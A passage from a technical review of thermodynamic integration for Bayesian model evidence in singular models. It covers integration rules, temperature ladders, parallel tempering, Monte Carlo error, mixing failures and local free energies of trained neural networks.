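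A temperature ladder with a good swap rate can still be too coarse for the trapezoidal rule. *Bayesian inference for hidden Markov models under genuine multimodality* (2026) reviews several derivations of an optimal swap rate of 0.234, some of which make strong assumptions about the target. Nabika and colleagues cite an optimal rate of 0.5 for a newer scheme that alternates between fixed sets of pairs. For $\lambda=10$ and four factors of ten in $\beta$, these rates correspond to about 17 and 31 intervals, with trapezoidal errors of 4.6 and 1.4. Someone with a ladder tuned for swapping should therefore use a better integration rule or stepping-stone sampling.

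### The variance-corrected rule

Friel, Hurn and Wyse reduce the error by using the slope of the curve, which every run already provides as minus the variance of the loss. The error of the trapezoidal rule on an interval depends on the second derivative, and the change in slope across the interval estimates that. For an interval from $a$ to $b$, the corrected area is

$$\frac{b-a}{2}\bigl(E_a+E_b\bigr)-\frac{(b-a)^2}{12}\bigl(V_a-V_b\bigr),$$

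where $E$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of $nL_n$ at each end.

On the $\lambda/\beta$ curve the correction removes the term $\lambda h^3/6$ and leaves an error of about $-\lambda h^5/30$ per interval. The total now falls with the fourth power of the number of intervals. These are the errors for equal ratios between 0.0001 and 1, as multiples of $\lambda$:

| Intervals | Trapezoidal | Corrected |
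|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6.17 | −5.28 |
| 10 | +1.36 | −0.24 |
| 20 | +0.33 | −0.014 |
| 40 | +0.08 | −0.001 |

With five intervals, the correction overshoots so far that it barely helps. It makes the estimate worse when neighbouring temperatures differ by more than a factor of about 7.

On the $w^2$ example with 10,000 observations, the correction changes the error from 0.31 to −0.03 for the fifth-power ladder, and from 0.16 to −0.007 for the geometric one. It fails on the even grid, where the variance at $\beta=0$ is almost nine million. There the correction subtracts 1,852 and gives an estimated free energy of −1,767, which is impossible because the excess loss in this example is never negative. When the correction exceeds the original estimate, the grid needs more temperatures near zero before either number can be trusted.

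A change of variable improves accuracy by a similar amount and doesn't require the variances. We plot $\beta$ times the excess loss against $\log\beta$, which gives a nearly flat curve, and apply the trapezoidal rule to it on the geometric ladder. We keep the ordinary rule for the interval next to zero. The error in the $w^2$ example is then −0.002. However, we must first subtract the lowest attainable loss and add its area back afterwards, and we know that loss only roughly. With these temperatures, a mistake of 1 in that loss causes an error of 0.02.

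### Choosing temperatures during the run

Friel, Hurn and Wyse also propose a ladder that adapts to the curve. It starts with runs at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0$. At each stage it picks the interval with the largest gap between its upper and lower rectangles, and places a new temperature where the tangents at the two ends cross:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\frac{E_a-E_b+aV_a-bV_b}{V_a-V_b}.$$

If the crossing lies outside the interval, which suggests an inflection, the method instead uses a weighted average of its endpoints. The user can stop when the bounds are close enough or keep adding temperatures, which is awkward with a power schedule.

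Their first test used the pine regressions, whose free energies are known exactly. They ran 10,000 iterations at each temperature and repeated everything 100 times. The table gives the average error in the free energy of the first model.

| Rungs | $(i/J)^5$ | $(i/J)^5$, corrected | Adaptive | Adaptive, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.657 | −0.097 | +0.436 | −0.043 |
| 20 | +0.163 | −0.004 | +0.113 | −0.006 |
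| 50 | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.025 | +0.004 |
| 100 | +0.006 | −0.001 | +0.010 | +0.004 |

Doubling the number of temperatures from 10 to 20 divides the uncorrected error of the fifth-power ladder by four, as the theory predicts. The correction matters far more than the adaptive placement. Using both adds about 1% to the running time.

The diabetes regressions have a much steeper curve. With 100,000 iterations per temperature and ten rungs, the standard method overestimates the first model's free energy by 3.64, and the corrected rule on an adaptive ladder underestimates it by 0.73. With twenty rungs, the errors are 0.88 and −0.04. Stepping-stone sampling on the fifth-power ladder is within 0.04 at every ladder size, so it is the better choice with ten rungs. With fifty rungs, the corrected rule on the adaptive ladder has a slightly smaller root mean square error, 0.040 against 0.045.

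The tangent rule may be partly to blame for the poor result with ten rungs. On a $\lambda/\beta$ curve the tangents cross at

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

the harmonic mean of the two temperatures. The point that minimises the remaining gap is the geometric mean, $\sqrt{ab}$. If $a=0.0001$ and $b=1$, the tangents cross at 0.0002, whereas the best point is 0.01. The algorithm therefore climbs from the hot end by doubling, and it refines the rest of the ladder only after it has nearly reached 1. In the $w^2$ example with 10,000 observations, its first interior point is at 0.000375 and it needs about eleven more to get to the top. If it runs out of rungs before then, it leaves one wide interval at the cold end, where the variance correction overshoots. Under the $\lambda/\beta$ law we could simply put the new point at the geometric mean whenever $a$ is above the plateau.

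The third test is closer to the problem of singular models. Friel, Hurn and Wyse fitted mixtures of three and four normal distributions to the velocities of 82 galaxies, starting from an expected loss of about 430,000 under the prior. With 200 adaptive temperatures and 50,000 iterations at each they obtained:

| Components | Corrected rule | Stepping-stone | Rectangle bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 228.84 | 228.75 | 227.87 to 229.86 |
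| 4 | 229.31 | 229.23 | 228.09 to 230.59 |

The two methods agree to within 0.1 and both slightly favour three components. Even with 200 temperatures, the bounds overlap almost completely, so they can't establish the order of the models. The rectangle bounds greatly overstate the likely error in the estimates, as their $1/J$ rate suggests. The exact values for these data are unknown, so the test can show that the methods agree but not that they are accurate. The variance estimates were reasonably reliable with 2,500 iterations per temperature, but discrepancies appeared with 1,000.

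### One draw at each of many temperatures

So far, a finer grid has seemed to compete with longer runs for the same computing budget. Malnati and colleagues argue that it need not. Suppose we have $N$ independent draws at $\beta_j$, which contribute $w_j^2\sigma_j^2/N$ to the variance. If we move each draw to its own nearby temperature with weight $w_j/N$, the contribution is

$$\sum_{k=1}^N\frac{w_j^2}{N^2}\,\sigma_{jk}^2\approx\frac{w_j^2\sigma_j^2}{N}.$$

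The sampling variance is the same, but the grid is now $N$ times finer and the discretisation error almost disappears. *Parallel power posterior analyses for fast computation of marginal likelihoods in phylogenetics* also notes that one likelihood sample per power posterior is sufficient in principle, but that more samples improve the accuracy considerably. This is true on a fixed ladder, but Malnati and colleagues get the same benefit by adding temperatures.

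Their method begins with evenly spaced temperatures and one draw at each. It divides the draws into consecutive groups, measures the standard deviation in each group, and places the next, larger set of temperatures with density proportional to that standard deviation. They repeat this a few times.

The test problem compares two models of 100 pairs of noisy measurements. One model has a single signal that is equally strong in both members of each pair, and the other adds a signal ten times stronger (in variance) in the second member. The path runs directly from one posterior to the other, and the exact log Bayes factor is 28.202. Malnati and colleagues drew two independent samples at each temperature, to imitate an upward and a downward sweep, and repeated the calculation 100 times.

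| Temperatures | Spread, even | Spread, adaptive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.299 | 0.124 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 2.7 |

Reducing the spread 2.7-fold has the same effect as taking about seven times as many draws. But the comparison is with an even grid, which few people would choose for such a steep curve, rather than with a fixed schedule that favours the ends. The gain over an even grid would be larger on a path from prior to posterior. If the standard deviation is proportional to $1/(\beta+1/n)$, the optimal density reduces the spread by a factor of about $\sqrt n/\log n$, which is 11 for 10,000 observations. A shifted geometric ladder achieves the same reduction without adapting. The adaptive method is most useful when we can't predict the curve's shape, as on a path between two posteriors.

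Markov chains complicate the argument because they lag behind a moving $\beta$, as in Lartillot and Philippe's quasistatic runs. Malnati and colleagues change $\beta$ after every step and average an upward and a downward sweep to reduce the lag. In their toy problem, the chain took about 100 steps to produce an independent draw. With 100,000 evenly spaced temperatures, the estimates averaged 29.3, 1.1 too high. With ten million adaptive temperatures, they averaged 28.206, with a spread of 0.021. Friel, Hurn and Wyse instead suggest that a moderate number of temperatures with long runs may be better than many short runs. The two recommendations suit different set-ups. Separate chains each have to discard their early draws, so splitting the budget among thousands of them would waste most of it, whereas a single chain moving slowly through the temperatures discards early draws only once per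 sweep.

Stojkova and Campbell (2019), in *Parallel Tempering via Simulated Tempering Without Normalizing Constants*, remove the ladder by letting the sampler move $\beta$ at random between 0 and 1. Such samplers normally need $Z(\beta)$ in advance, or they get stuck at one end. Stojkova and Campbell avoid this by choosing a prior for $\beta$ that gives the joint density the same maximum at every temperature. The chain still doesn't spend equal time at every temperature. With a flat prior on $w$, its time near $\beta$ is proportional to the volume around the peak, which shrinks like $\beta^{-\lambda}$. For $\lambda=1$ this is the ideal density $1/\beta$. For $\lambda=10$ the chain would spend nearly all its time near $\beta=0$, so the method looks unsuitable for models with a large learning coefficient.

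### Fitting the whole curve

The trapezoidal rule uses only neighbouring points, although the curve is much smoother than the rule requires. Xi, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* that, under a mild condition, the expected loss is an analytic function of $\beta$ from 0 to 1. An analytic function has a convergent power series around every point, so its exact values on any short interval determine it everywhere. In principle, we could therefore work out the cold end of the curve from hot temperatures alone.

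The condition is that the prior mean of $e^{\varepsilon nL_n}$ is finite for some $\varepsilon>0$, which means the power posterior must still exist at a slightly negative $\beta$. The Gaussian example with a Cauchy prior fails this condition. A singular model meets it if its parameter set is compact and its loss is bounded, because the condition depends on large losses, not on the shape of the set of best parameters.

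Averages estimated from samples are noisy, so Xi and colleagues fit a smooth curve to them. They estimate the averages and the curve's slopes with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples from the prior to the posterior. They then fit both with a Gaussian process, which is a regression method that treats the unknown curve as a random function. Its mean function is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most 2. Integrating the fitted curve gives the free energy. A second version fits $\log Z(\beta)$ directly.

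They tested the method on a logistic regression for the Sonar data set, with 100 repetitions at each setting. The fitted curve gave a lower mean squared error than the trapezoidal rule, Simpson's rule or the sampler's own estimate of $Z$. Its error was the same on a coarser and a finer temperature ladder, while the errors of the other methods changed. They did not include the variance-corrected trapezoidal rule, which uses the same slopes, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the Gaussian process. The reference value came from Simpson's rule on 130 evenly spaced temperatures, and an even grid can be inaccurate near zero.

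A ratio of polynomials is a good choice for regular models. The curve in the Gaussian example, $50/(100\beta+1)$, has exactly this form, so three noiseless values would determine it. The same form, $\lambda/(\beta+b)$ plus a constant, describes the middle range of a singular model with multiplicity 1. With higher multiplicity, the curve contains a factor of $1/\log n\beta$, and in models without odd parity, noise adds a term in $1/\sqrt\beta$. No ratio of low-degree polynomials matches either over many orders of magnitude of $\beta$, so the Gaussian process would have to fit what the ratio misses. Fitting in $\log\beta$ would probably make that easier, since both terms change slowly on that scale once multiplied by $\beta$.

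## How large is the sampling error, and when does sampling fail?

With a geometric ladder and $M$ Markov chain steps in total, the sampling error of the free energy is about $(\log n)\sqrt{\lambda\tau/M}$, where $\tau$ is the autocorrelation time, the number of steps equivalent to one independent draw. The formula holds only if every chain explores its whole power posterior. In singular models, a chain can get stuck in part of the posterior while its losses look normal, and the true error is then much larger.

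### The Monte Carlo error of the integral

Suppose the chain at $\beta_j$ runs for $N_j$ steps, and let $r_k$ be the correlation between losses $k$ steps apart. The average loss then has variance $\sigma_j^2\tau_j/N_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the loss and

$$\tau_j = 1 + 2(r_1 + r_2 + \cdots).$$

If the chains are independent and the trapezoidal rule gives $\beta_j$ the weight $w_j$,

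$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F) = \sum_j \frac{w_j^2\sigma_j^2\tau_j}{N_j}.$$

On a ladder with $J$ equal ratios from $1/n$ to 1, $w_j$ is approximately $\beta_j\log n/J$. The $\lambda/\beta$ law gives $\sigma_j = \sqrt\lambda/\beta_j$. The factors of $\beta_j$ cancel, so every temperature contributes equally. With $N_j = M/J$ and the same $\tau$ everywhere,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F) \approx J\cdot\frac{(\log n)^2\lambda}{J^2}\cdot\frac{\tau J}{M} = \frac{(\log n)^2\lambda\tau}{M}.$$

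The number of temperatures cancels too. For $\lambda = 10$, $n = 10^4$, $\tau = 100$ and $M = 100{,}000$, the standard error of the free energy is 0.92. Comparing two such models doubles the variance, so the standard error of the difference is 1.3, which corresponds to a factor of 3.7 in the Bayes factor. Reducing the standard error of one free energy to 0.1 would take 8.5 million steps.

Dividing by $\log n$ gives the learning coefficient a standard error of $\sqrt{\lambda\tau/M}$, which is 0.1 here. Using the area between two inverse temperatures gives the same error if all $M$ steps go into that range. Imai's variance estimator does not require the lowest attainable loss, but it is noisier. With independent draws from a gamma distribution, its standard error is $\sqrt{(2\lambda^2+6\lambda)/M}$, so at $\lambda = 10$ it needs 26 times as many draws for the same standard error.

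The choice of ladder determines how much the noisy region near the prior adds to the error. One example is a regular Gaussian model in which $\sigma = \sqrt\lambda/(\beta + 1/n)$, with 10,000 observations, twenty intervals and runs of equal length. The ladder $(i/20)^5$ gives a standard error 26% above the best possible. An evenly spaced ladder gives a standard error 124 times the best possible, nearly all of it from $\beta = 0$.

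### Dividing the steps among temperatures

Cold chains usually mix more slowly than hot ones. For a fixed total number of steps, the variance is smallest when

$$N_j \propto w_j\sigma_j\sqrt{\tau_j}.$$

On a geometric ladder this means $N_j\propto\sqrt{\tau_j}$. If $\tau$ is 10 on the hotter half of the ladder and 1,000 on the colder half, each cold chain should run ten times as long as each hot one. This lowers the standard error by 23% compared with runs of equal length. Running every chain until it has the same number of effectively independent draws, which means $N_j\propto\tau_j$, gives exactly the same variance as runs of equal length.

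The best number of temperatures depends on how many early steps each chain has to discard. Suppose that we have 100,000 steps in total and each chain discards its first 1,000, with $\lambda$, $n$ and $\tau$ as before:

| Intervals | Steps kept | Trapezoidal error | Sampling error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80,000 | 3.29 | 1.03 | 3.45 |
| 40 | 60,000 | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
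| 50 | 50,000 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 80 | 20,000 | 0.20 | 2.06 | 2.07 |

With only twenty intervals, the variance-corrected rule does better than any of these, because it reduces the discretisation error to about 0.14 and leaves 80,000 steps for sampling.

A test by Briol, Oates and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic Integration*, shows what happens when users ignore both errors. They compared 56 logistic regressions by thermodynamic integration, keeping the data fixed. The model that came out on top changed with the random seed of the Markov chains. They then fitted Gaussian processes to both the loss and the expected-loss curve, which gave a distribution for the numerical error. Most of that error came from the grid of temperatures and not from the sampling. (This split depends on the assumed smoothness of the curve.)

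### How reliable are reported error bars?

To estimate $\tau$, we need a run many times longer than $\tau$. Peña and Jenkins (2025), in *Closing the Evidence Gap*, use overlapping batch means, which compare the averages of long stretches of the chain, and allow for correlations between temperatures. They used their sampler, reddemcee, to fit models with different numbers of planets to measurements of the star HD 20794. For each model, they compared the average error bar on the free energy with the actual spread between repeated runs. The steps per independent draw below are for the $\beta = 1$ chain, averaged over the parameters.

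| Model | Steps per independent draw | Error bar ÷ actual spread |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 13 | 11.4 |
| One circular orbit | 21 | 0.48 |
| Two circular orbits | 53 | 0.75 |
| Three circular orbits | 59 | 2.03 |
| Three elliptical orbits | 250 | 0.63 |
| Four elliptical orbits | 330 | 0.27 |

Peña and Jenkins's error bars range from eleven times too wide to almost four times too narrow, so their conclusion that the bars track the spread between runs is too generous. The bars are narrowest for the model that mixes most slowly. The nested sampler in the same comparison did worse, with ratios between 0.04 and 0.12 for every model with planets. Repeating the whole calculation with new seeds takes a lot of computation but gives a more trustworthy error estimate.

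### Slow mixing along valleys

The cross $K = u^2v^2$ shows why cold chains slow down. On the arm where $v$ is near 0, the standard deviation of $v$ at a given $u$ is

$$\frac{1}{|u|\sqrt{2n\beta}}.$$

With a million observations and $u = 1/2$, this width is 0.0014 at $\beta = 1$. A sampler that takes steps of that size in every direction moves along the arm as a random walk, so it needs about $(1/0.0014)^2$, or 500,000, steps to travel a distance of 1. At $\beta = 0.0001$ the arm is a hundred times wider and 50 steps are enough. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves in a more consistent direction, so it would need roughly 700 gradient evaluations at $\beta = 1$. A curved valley is harder to sample because the sampler has to keep changing direction.

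The acceptance rate does not reveal this problem. *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm When Parameters Are Non-identifiable* (Nagata and Mototake, 2024) derives the acceptance rate of a Metropolis sampler that changes one coordinate at a time with large steps. At a fixed step size, the rate falls like $1/\sqrt n$ for $K = w^2$ but only like $1/\log n$ for $K = u^2v^2$. Going from $10^4$ to $10^8$ observations divides the rate by 100 for $w^2$ and by 2 for $u^2v^2$. The rate stays high on the cross because one coordinate can move almost freely along each arm, so most accepted moves stay on the current arm. For $K = u^2v^4$, the rate for $u$ doesn't fall at all, while the rate for $v$ falls like $\log n/n^{1/4}$, so the two coordinates need different step sizes. Simulations of both singular examples agreed with these rates when the steps were large. The usual advice to aim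 for an acceptance rate of 0.234 comes from theory that assumes a regular target.

The autocorrelation time of the loss can also be misleading. On an arm of $u^2v^2$, the excess loss has the same gamma distribution at every $u$ away from the centre. A chain can therefore have a short $\tau$ for the loss even if it has explored only one arm. In this example the mistake is fairly harmless because the other arm has the same losses.

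When $K = u^2v^4$, a chain that stays on one arm of the zero set can give the wrong learning coefficient. The correct value is $1/4$, which comes from the arm where $v$ is near 0. On the arm where $u$ is near 0, the loss rises quadratically in $u$, so a chain there gives an estimate of $1/2$. With a uniform prior on $[-1,1]^2$ and a million observations, only 1.6% of the posterior has $|v| > 1/2$, but a small-step chain that starts in that region may need something like 100,000 steps to leave. Until then, it gives a steady estimate of twice the correct value, with a small error bar.

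### The bias from starting at the previous chain's last draw

Even a chain that mixes properly starts with losses typical of the previous temperature. Suppose the average loss approaches its new equilibrium exponentially, in step with the correlations $r_k = e^{-2k/\tau}$. In a run from the prior towards the posterior, the first draw at $\beta_j$ has a mean loss that is too high by about $\lambda\log n/(J\beta_j)$. Averaged over $N_j$ steps, this becomes an error of

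$$\frac{\lambda\log n}{J\beta_j}\cdot\frac{\tau}{2N_j}.$$

Multiplying by the weights $\beta_j\log n/J$ and adding up the temperatures gives a total bias of

$$\frac{(\log n)^2\lambda\tau}{2M},$$

which is half the sampling variance. In the example with a standard error of 0.92, an upward run that discards nothing is too high by 0.42 on average, and a downward run is too low by 0.42. The bias shrinks faster than the sampling error as $M$ grows, but it is the larger of the two whenever the standard error exceeds 2.

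Discarding the samples from the first few multiples of $\tau$ at each temperature removes nearly all of this bias. Methods that change $\beta$ at every step cannot discard samples this way. Schlitter and Husmeier proposed running these methods at several lengths and extrapolating to zero bias. In preliminary tests, Grzegorczyk and colleagues found that one longer run with the same total computation worked about as well.

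### Jumps between regions

The worst errors come from posteriors that move from one region to another as $\beta$ rises. Suppose region A has learning coefficient 2, region B has learning coefficient 10, and the lowest total loss $nL_n$ in B is 553 below that in A. With 10,000 observations, this is a gap of 0.055 per observation. If both regions have multiplicity 1 and similar constants, the log odds of B against A are

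$$553\beta - (10-2)\log(n\beta).$$

Region A is more probable at intermediate temperatures because it has more volume, and region B is more probable at low temperatures because it fits better. The two regions are equally probable at $\beta = 0.1$, where their mean losses differ by $553 - 8/0.1 = 473$, so the log odds change by 473 per unit of $\beta$. Most of the switch happens between $\beta = 0.095$ and 0.105, and the expected-loss curve drops by about 473 over that range.

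At $\beta = 0.1$ the variance of the loss is about 56,500, and nearly all of it comes from the gap between the regions. Imai's estimator would give 565 at that temperature, although neither region has a learning coefficient above 10. The trapezoidal rule can also be off by around 10 in either direction with twenty geometric intervals.

These figures assume the sampler moves freely between the regions. A real chain may stay in A long after B has become more probable. An upward run that switches only at $\beta = 0.2$ overestimates the free energy by 50, and a downward run that stays in B until $\beta = 0.05$ underestimates it by 22. Within each region the losses follow a smooth $\lambda/\beta$ curve, so the usual formula would still give a sampling error of about 1.

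### Plummer's tempering experiments

Plummer's March 2026 paper on thermodynamic response functions looks for such transitions in three singular models. Plummer ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a logarithmic grid of inverse temperatures and tracked one feature of each model:

| Model | Feature | Reported change as $\beta$ rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two normals with means $\pm\mu$ | $\lvert\mu\rvert$ | The components separate |
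| Reduced-rank regression | Second singular value of the coefficient matrix | Falls towards 0 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | Effective number of active units | Falls |

For the network, each hidden unit has a strength $s_j$, which is the size of its output weight times the size of its input weight. The effective number of units is $(\sum s_j)^2/\sum s_j^2$. In all three models, $\beta$ times the variance of the feature peaks at an intermediate temperature. Plummer interprets these peaks as points where the posterior reorganises.

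The experiments do show that the structure of the fitted model changes with temperature, so a single chain at $\beta = 1$ would miss part of what happens along the path. They don't show that the posterior jumps. A peak in $\beta$ times a variance can occur without any competing regions. In the Gaussian example with 100 observations and prior variance 1, the feature $w^2$ gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(w^2) = \frac{2\beta}{(100\beta+1)^2},$$

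which peaks at $\beta = 0.01$. That is only where the data begin to outweigh the prior, in a regular model whose posterior has one peak at every temperature.

Plummer proves that a feature's mean cannot change faster with $\beta$ than the feature's standard deviation times that of the loss, so an abrupt change needs large fluctuations in at least one of them. The paper plots only the feature, its scaled variance and a measure of predictive complexity. Plotting the variance of the loss would have been more informative. The paper also gives neither the sample sizes nor convergence checks, so a reader can't tell a transition from a chain that failed to mix.

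For the mixture model, Plummer describes the posterior as settling on one of two symmetric modes, $\mu$ or $-\mu$. With a symmetric prior, the exact posterior gives both modes equal weight at every temperature, so a chain that stays in one has not mixed. This would not affect the free energy estimate, because the losses in the two modes are identical, and it would not show in the plot of $|\mu|$, which is also the same in both modes.

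### Parallel tempering and its exchange rate

Parallel tempering lets cold chains receive parameters from hot ones. Hukushima and Nemoto (1996), in *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*, developed it for physical systems that get trapped in local minima, and several other groups found it independently in the early 1990s. For a hotter chain at $\beta_a$ with parameter $w_a$ and a colder one at $\beta_b$ with parameter $w_b$, the sampler accepts a swap with probability

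$$\min\left(1,\;e^{(\beta_b-\beta_a)\,(nL_n(w_b)-nL_n(w_a))}\right).$$

The sampler always accepts a swap between two chains if the colder chain has the higher loss. Swaps leave the distribution at each temperature unchanged, so the same draws can be used for thermodynamic integration.

Iba, in *Extended Ensemble Monte Carlo*, shows that the average logarithm of the exponential is minus the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between neighbours. Under the gamma approximation that sum is $\lambda(\rho-1)^2/\rho$, where $\rho = \beta_b/\beta_a$. Nagata and Watanabe (2006), in *Exchange Monte Carlo Method for Bayesian Learning of Singular Learning Machines*, proposed parallel tempering for singular models, and *Algebraic Geometric Study of Exchange Monte Carlo Method* (Nagata and Watanabe, 2007) analyses both this divergence and the average exchange rate for large $n$. The incomplete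 beta function given earlier for the swap rate yields these values:

| $\rho$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.000001 |

When neighbouring temperatures are close, the rate is approximately

$$1 - \frac{\rho-1}{\sqrt\pi}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\lambda+\tfrac12)}{\Gamma(\lambda)},$$

and the ratio of gamma functions is close to $\sqrt\lambda$ for large $\lambda$. So the number of temperatures must grow like $\sqrt\lambda$, as it does for stepping-stone sampling. Iba gets the same square-root growth for physical systems, with the system's size in place of $\lambda$.

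A good exchange rate is not enough if the posterior jumps, because swaps only move existing parameters between temperatures. In the example with regions A and B, some chain has to find B first. The log odds of B reach their minimum of $-31.8$ at $\beta = 8/553 = 0.014$, so in equilibrium only about one draw in 60 trillion at that temperature is in B. A parameter that starts near the prior must pass through this bottleneck to reach B at the cold end, however often the chains swap.

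Iba warns that parallel tempering fails at transitions of this kind, which physicists call first-order, and recommends multicanonical sampling for them. That method uses weights learned in preliminary runs to sample all losses in a chosen range equally often, including losses that are rare at every temperature. It would not help in the present example, because among parameters with a loss 20 above A's minimum, those in B are still outnumbered by a factor of about $e^{32}$.

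### Adapting the ladder with reddemcee

A geometric ladder gives uneven exchange rates when $\beta^2$ times the variance of the loss varies with $\beta$, as in the planet model with three elliptical orbits, where this quantity has a small second peak near $\beta = 0.4$. Peña and Jenkins's program reddemcee adjusts the temperatures during an early part of the run. The user can choose among five targets for the adjustment, such as equal exchange rates or large distances between swapped parameters. Continual adjustment can make the chains sample from the wrong distribution, so the program then freezes the ladder and discards the draws made while it was moving.

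In one test the posterior was concentrated on thin spherical shells in 15 dimensions, with an exact free energy of 24.911. The ladder took nearly its final shape within 5% of a long run. Aiming for distant swaps gave about a quarter more independent draws per second than aiming for equal exchange rates. With equal exchange rates and 16 temperatures, the free energies were:

| Method | Free energy |
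|---|---|
| Trapezoidal rule | 26.18 |
| Smooth monotone curve | 25.03 |
| Stepping-stone | 24.937 |
| Smooth curve, then bridge sampling | 24.939 |

Even with an adapted ladder, the trapezoidal rule was off by more than 1. Adaptation also relies on the regions the chains have already found, so it can place more temperatures around a known jump but cannot detect one that every chain has missed.

### Control variates

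We can sometimes reduce the variance of the average loss without running the chains for longer. A control variate is a function whose mean under the power posterior is known to be 0. Adding a suitable multiple of it to the loss leaves the mean unchanged and can cancel much of the noise. Oates, Papamarkou and Girolami build such functions from the gradient of the log posterior, which samplers such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo compute anyway. In one dimension, integration by parts shows that

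$$g'(w) + g(w)\,\frac{d}{dw}\log p_\beta(w)$$

has mean 0 for any smooth $g$, provided that $g\,p_\beta$ vanishes at the ends of the range.

In the Gaussian example with 100 observations and prior variance 1, the choice $g = w$ gives the control variate $1-(100\beta+1)w^2$. Adding $50/(100\beta+1)$ times this to the excess loss $50w^2$ leaves the constant $50/(100\beta+1)$, so a single draw gives the exact height of the curve.

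The same recipe can fail for singular models. For $K = u^2v^2$ with a uniform prior on the square, applying it in the $u$ direction gives $1-2n\beta u^2v^2$. The recipe assumes that this expression has mean 0, which would make the mean excess loss exactly $1/(2\beta)$. The boundary condition fails, however, because $K = 0$ on a cross whose arms reach the edge of the square, so the density there is not small. With a million observations at $\beta = 1$, the method would return 0.5 with zero variance, while the correct value is 0.437.

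A Gaussian prior with standard deviation $h$ removes the boundary and makes the control variate

$$1-2n\beta u^2v^2-\frac{u^2}{h^2}.$$

For $h = 2$ and $n\beta = 10^4$, using it to cancel the loss term reduces the variance about sixfold for independent draws. The remaining noise comes from $u^2$, which depends on how far along the arm the chain has travelled. The chain mixes slowly in that direction, so the gain for a real Markov chain may be much smaller. Control variates also cannot correct for a region that the chain never visits.

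### Checking a run

Running the ladder in both directions is a good test for lag and jumps. If the only problem is a slight lag, the two free energies should differ on average by about the sampling variance of one run, which is 0.85 in the example where the standard error is 0.92. In the example with regions A and B, they would differ by 72. The two runs need separate starting points, because a downward run that begins where the upward run ended may reproduce its error.

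The losses provide another check, since the slope of the expected-loss curve must equal minus the variance. For neighbouring inverse temperatures $a < b$, with mean losses $E_a$ and $E_b$ and variances $V_a$ and $V_b$,

$$E_a-E_b\approx(b-a)\sqrt{V_aV_b}.$$

This is exact on a $\lambda/\beta$ curve. Suppose the upward run that switches regions at $\beta = 0.2$ has temperatures at 0.158 and 0.251. The mean loss falls by about 525 between them, but the fall predicted from the variances is 10. A discrepancy that large means the chains are in different regions or the curve bends sharply between the two temperatures. We can add temperatures there and start new chains from both sides. With parallel tempering, it also helps to count how often a parameter travels from the hottest chain to the coldest and back, because neighbouring chains can swap frequently without any parameter making the full trip.

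All these checks can pass when every chain has missed the same region. If both the upward and downward runs stayed in A, their free energies would agree and their slopes would match their variances, but both estimates would be too high by 479. Starting some chains from the best solutions found by separate optimisation runs makes this less likely, but no check on the draws can rule it out.

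## Does the method work for neural networks and for a single trained solution?

The identity behind thermodynamic integration holds for neural networks, as for any other model, and for the neighbourhood of a single trained solution. In practice, though, estimating a free energy to within one log unit can take hundreds of temperatures and millions of sampling steps, and the samplers that suit large networks introduce their own biases. Researchers therefore usually run a chain at one temperature and estimate only the local learning coefficient.

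### The local free energy

Let $w^*$ be the weights of a trained network. To confine the free energy to its neighbourhood, we replace the prior with a normalised Gaussian $g_h$ centred at $w^*$, with standard deviation $h$ in each of the $d$ directions:

$$F_{\text{loc}}(\beta) = -\log\int e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\,g_h(w)\,dw, \qquad g_h(w) = \frac{e^{-|w-w^*|^2/2h^2}}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}.$$

Since $g_h$ integrates to 1, $F_{\text{loc}}(0) = 0$, and the earlier derivation carries over unchanged:

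$$F_{\text{loc}}(1) = \int_0^1 E_\beta[nL_n]\,d\beta.$$

We now take the mean under the local power posterior, which is proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n}g_h$. At $\beta = 0$ this is the Gaussian, which we can sample directly, and at $\beta = 1$ it is the local posterior.

Barajas-Solano (2026), in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, instead integrates the likelihood times the original prior over a small ball $B$ around $w^*$. If $F(B)$ is the resulting free energy, then $e^{F-F(B)}$ is the posterior probability that the parameters lie in $B$. The local free energy computed with the normalised Gaussian can't be interpreted this way because it leaves out the prior mass of the neighbourhood. We should therefore compare the local free energies of two trained networks only at the same $h$.

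### What the width does to the curve

Suppose the loss near $w^*$ is quadratic, with curvatures $c_1,\dots,c_d$. The local power posterior is then Gaussian, and the mean excess loss times $\beta$ is

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{n\beta c_ih^2}{1+n\beta c_ih^2}.$$

A direction contributes almost $1/2$ if its curvature is well above $1/(n\beta h^2)$ and almost nothing if its curvature is well below that. Widening the Gaussian therefore makes more directions contribute, just as raising $\beta$ does. In a singular model, the directions with no curvature contribute at higher order or not at all. The sum settles at $\lambda$ only if there is a range of $\beta$ in which no further directions start to contribute.

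A narrow Gaussian also shortens the ladder, since the plateau near $\beta = 0$ extends to larger $\beta$. But it can cut off part of the geometry we want to measure, as it did for the cross $u^2v^2$. A wide Gaussian can let the chain move to a different solution with lower loss.

The word "local" can be misleading in high dimensions, because a typical draw from $g_h$ lies about $h\sqrt d$ from the centre. For the network in Barajas-Solano's study, with $h = 1$ and 20,601 weights, this distance is about 144.

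### A full ladder compared with one temperature

The usual local estimate, which Lau and colleagues proposed, is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\bigl(E_\beta[L_n]-L_n(w^*)\bigr), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

It takes one chain, whereas a conventional temperature ladder takes about fifty. *The Controlled Thermodynamic Integral for Bayesian Model Comparison* (2014) uses the ladder $(i/50)^5$ throughout and describes it as widely used.

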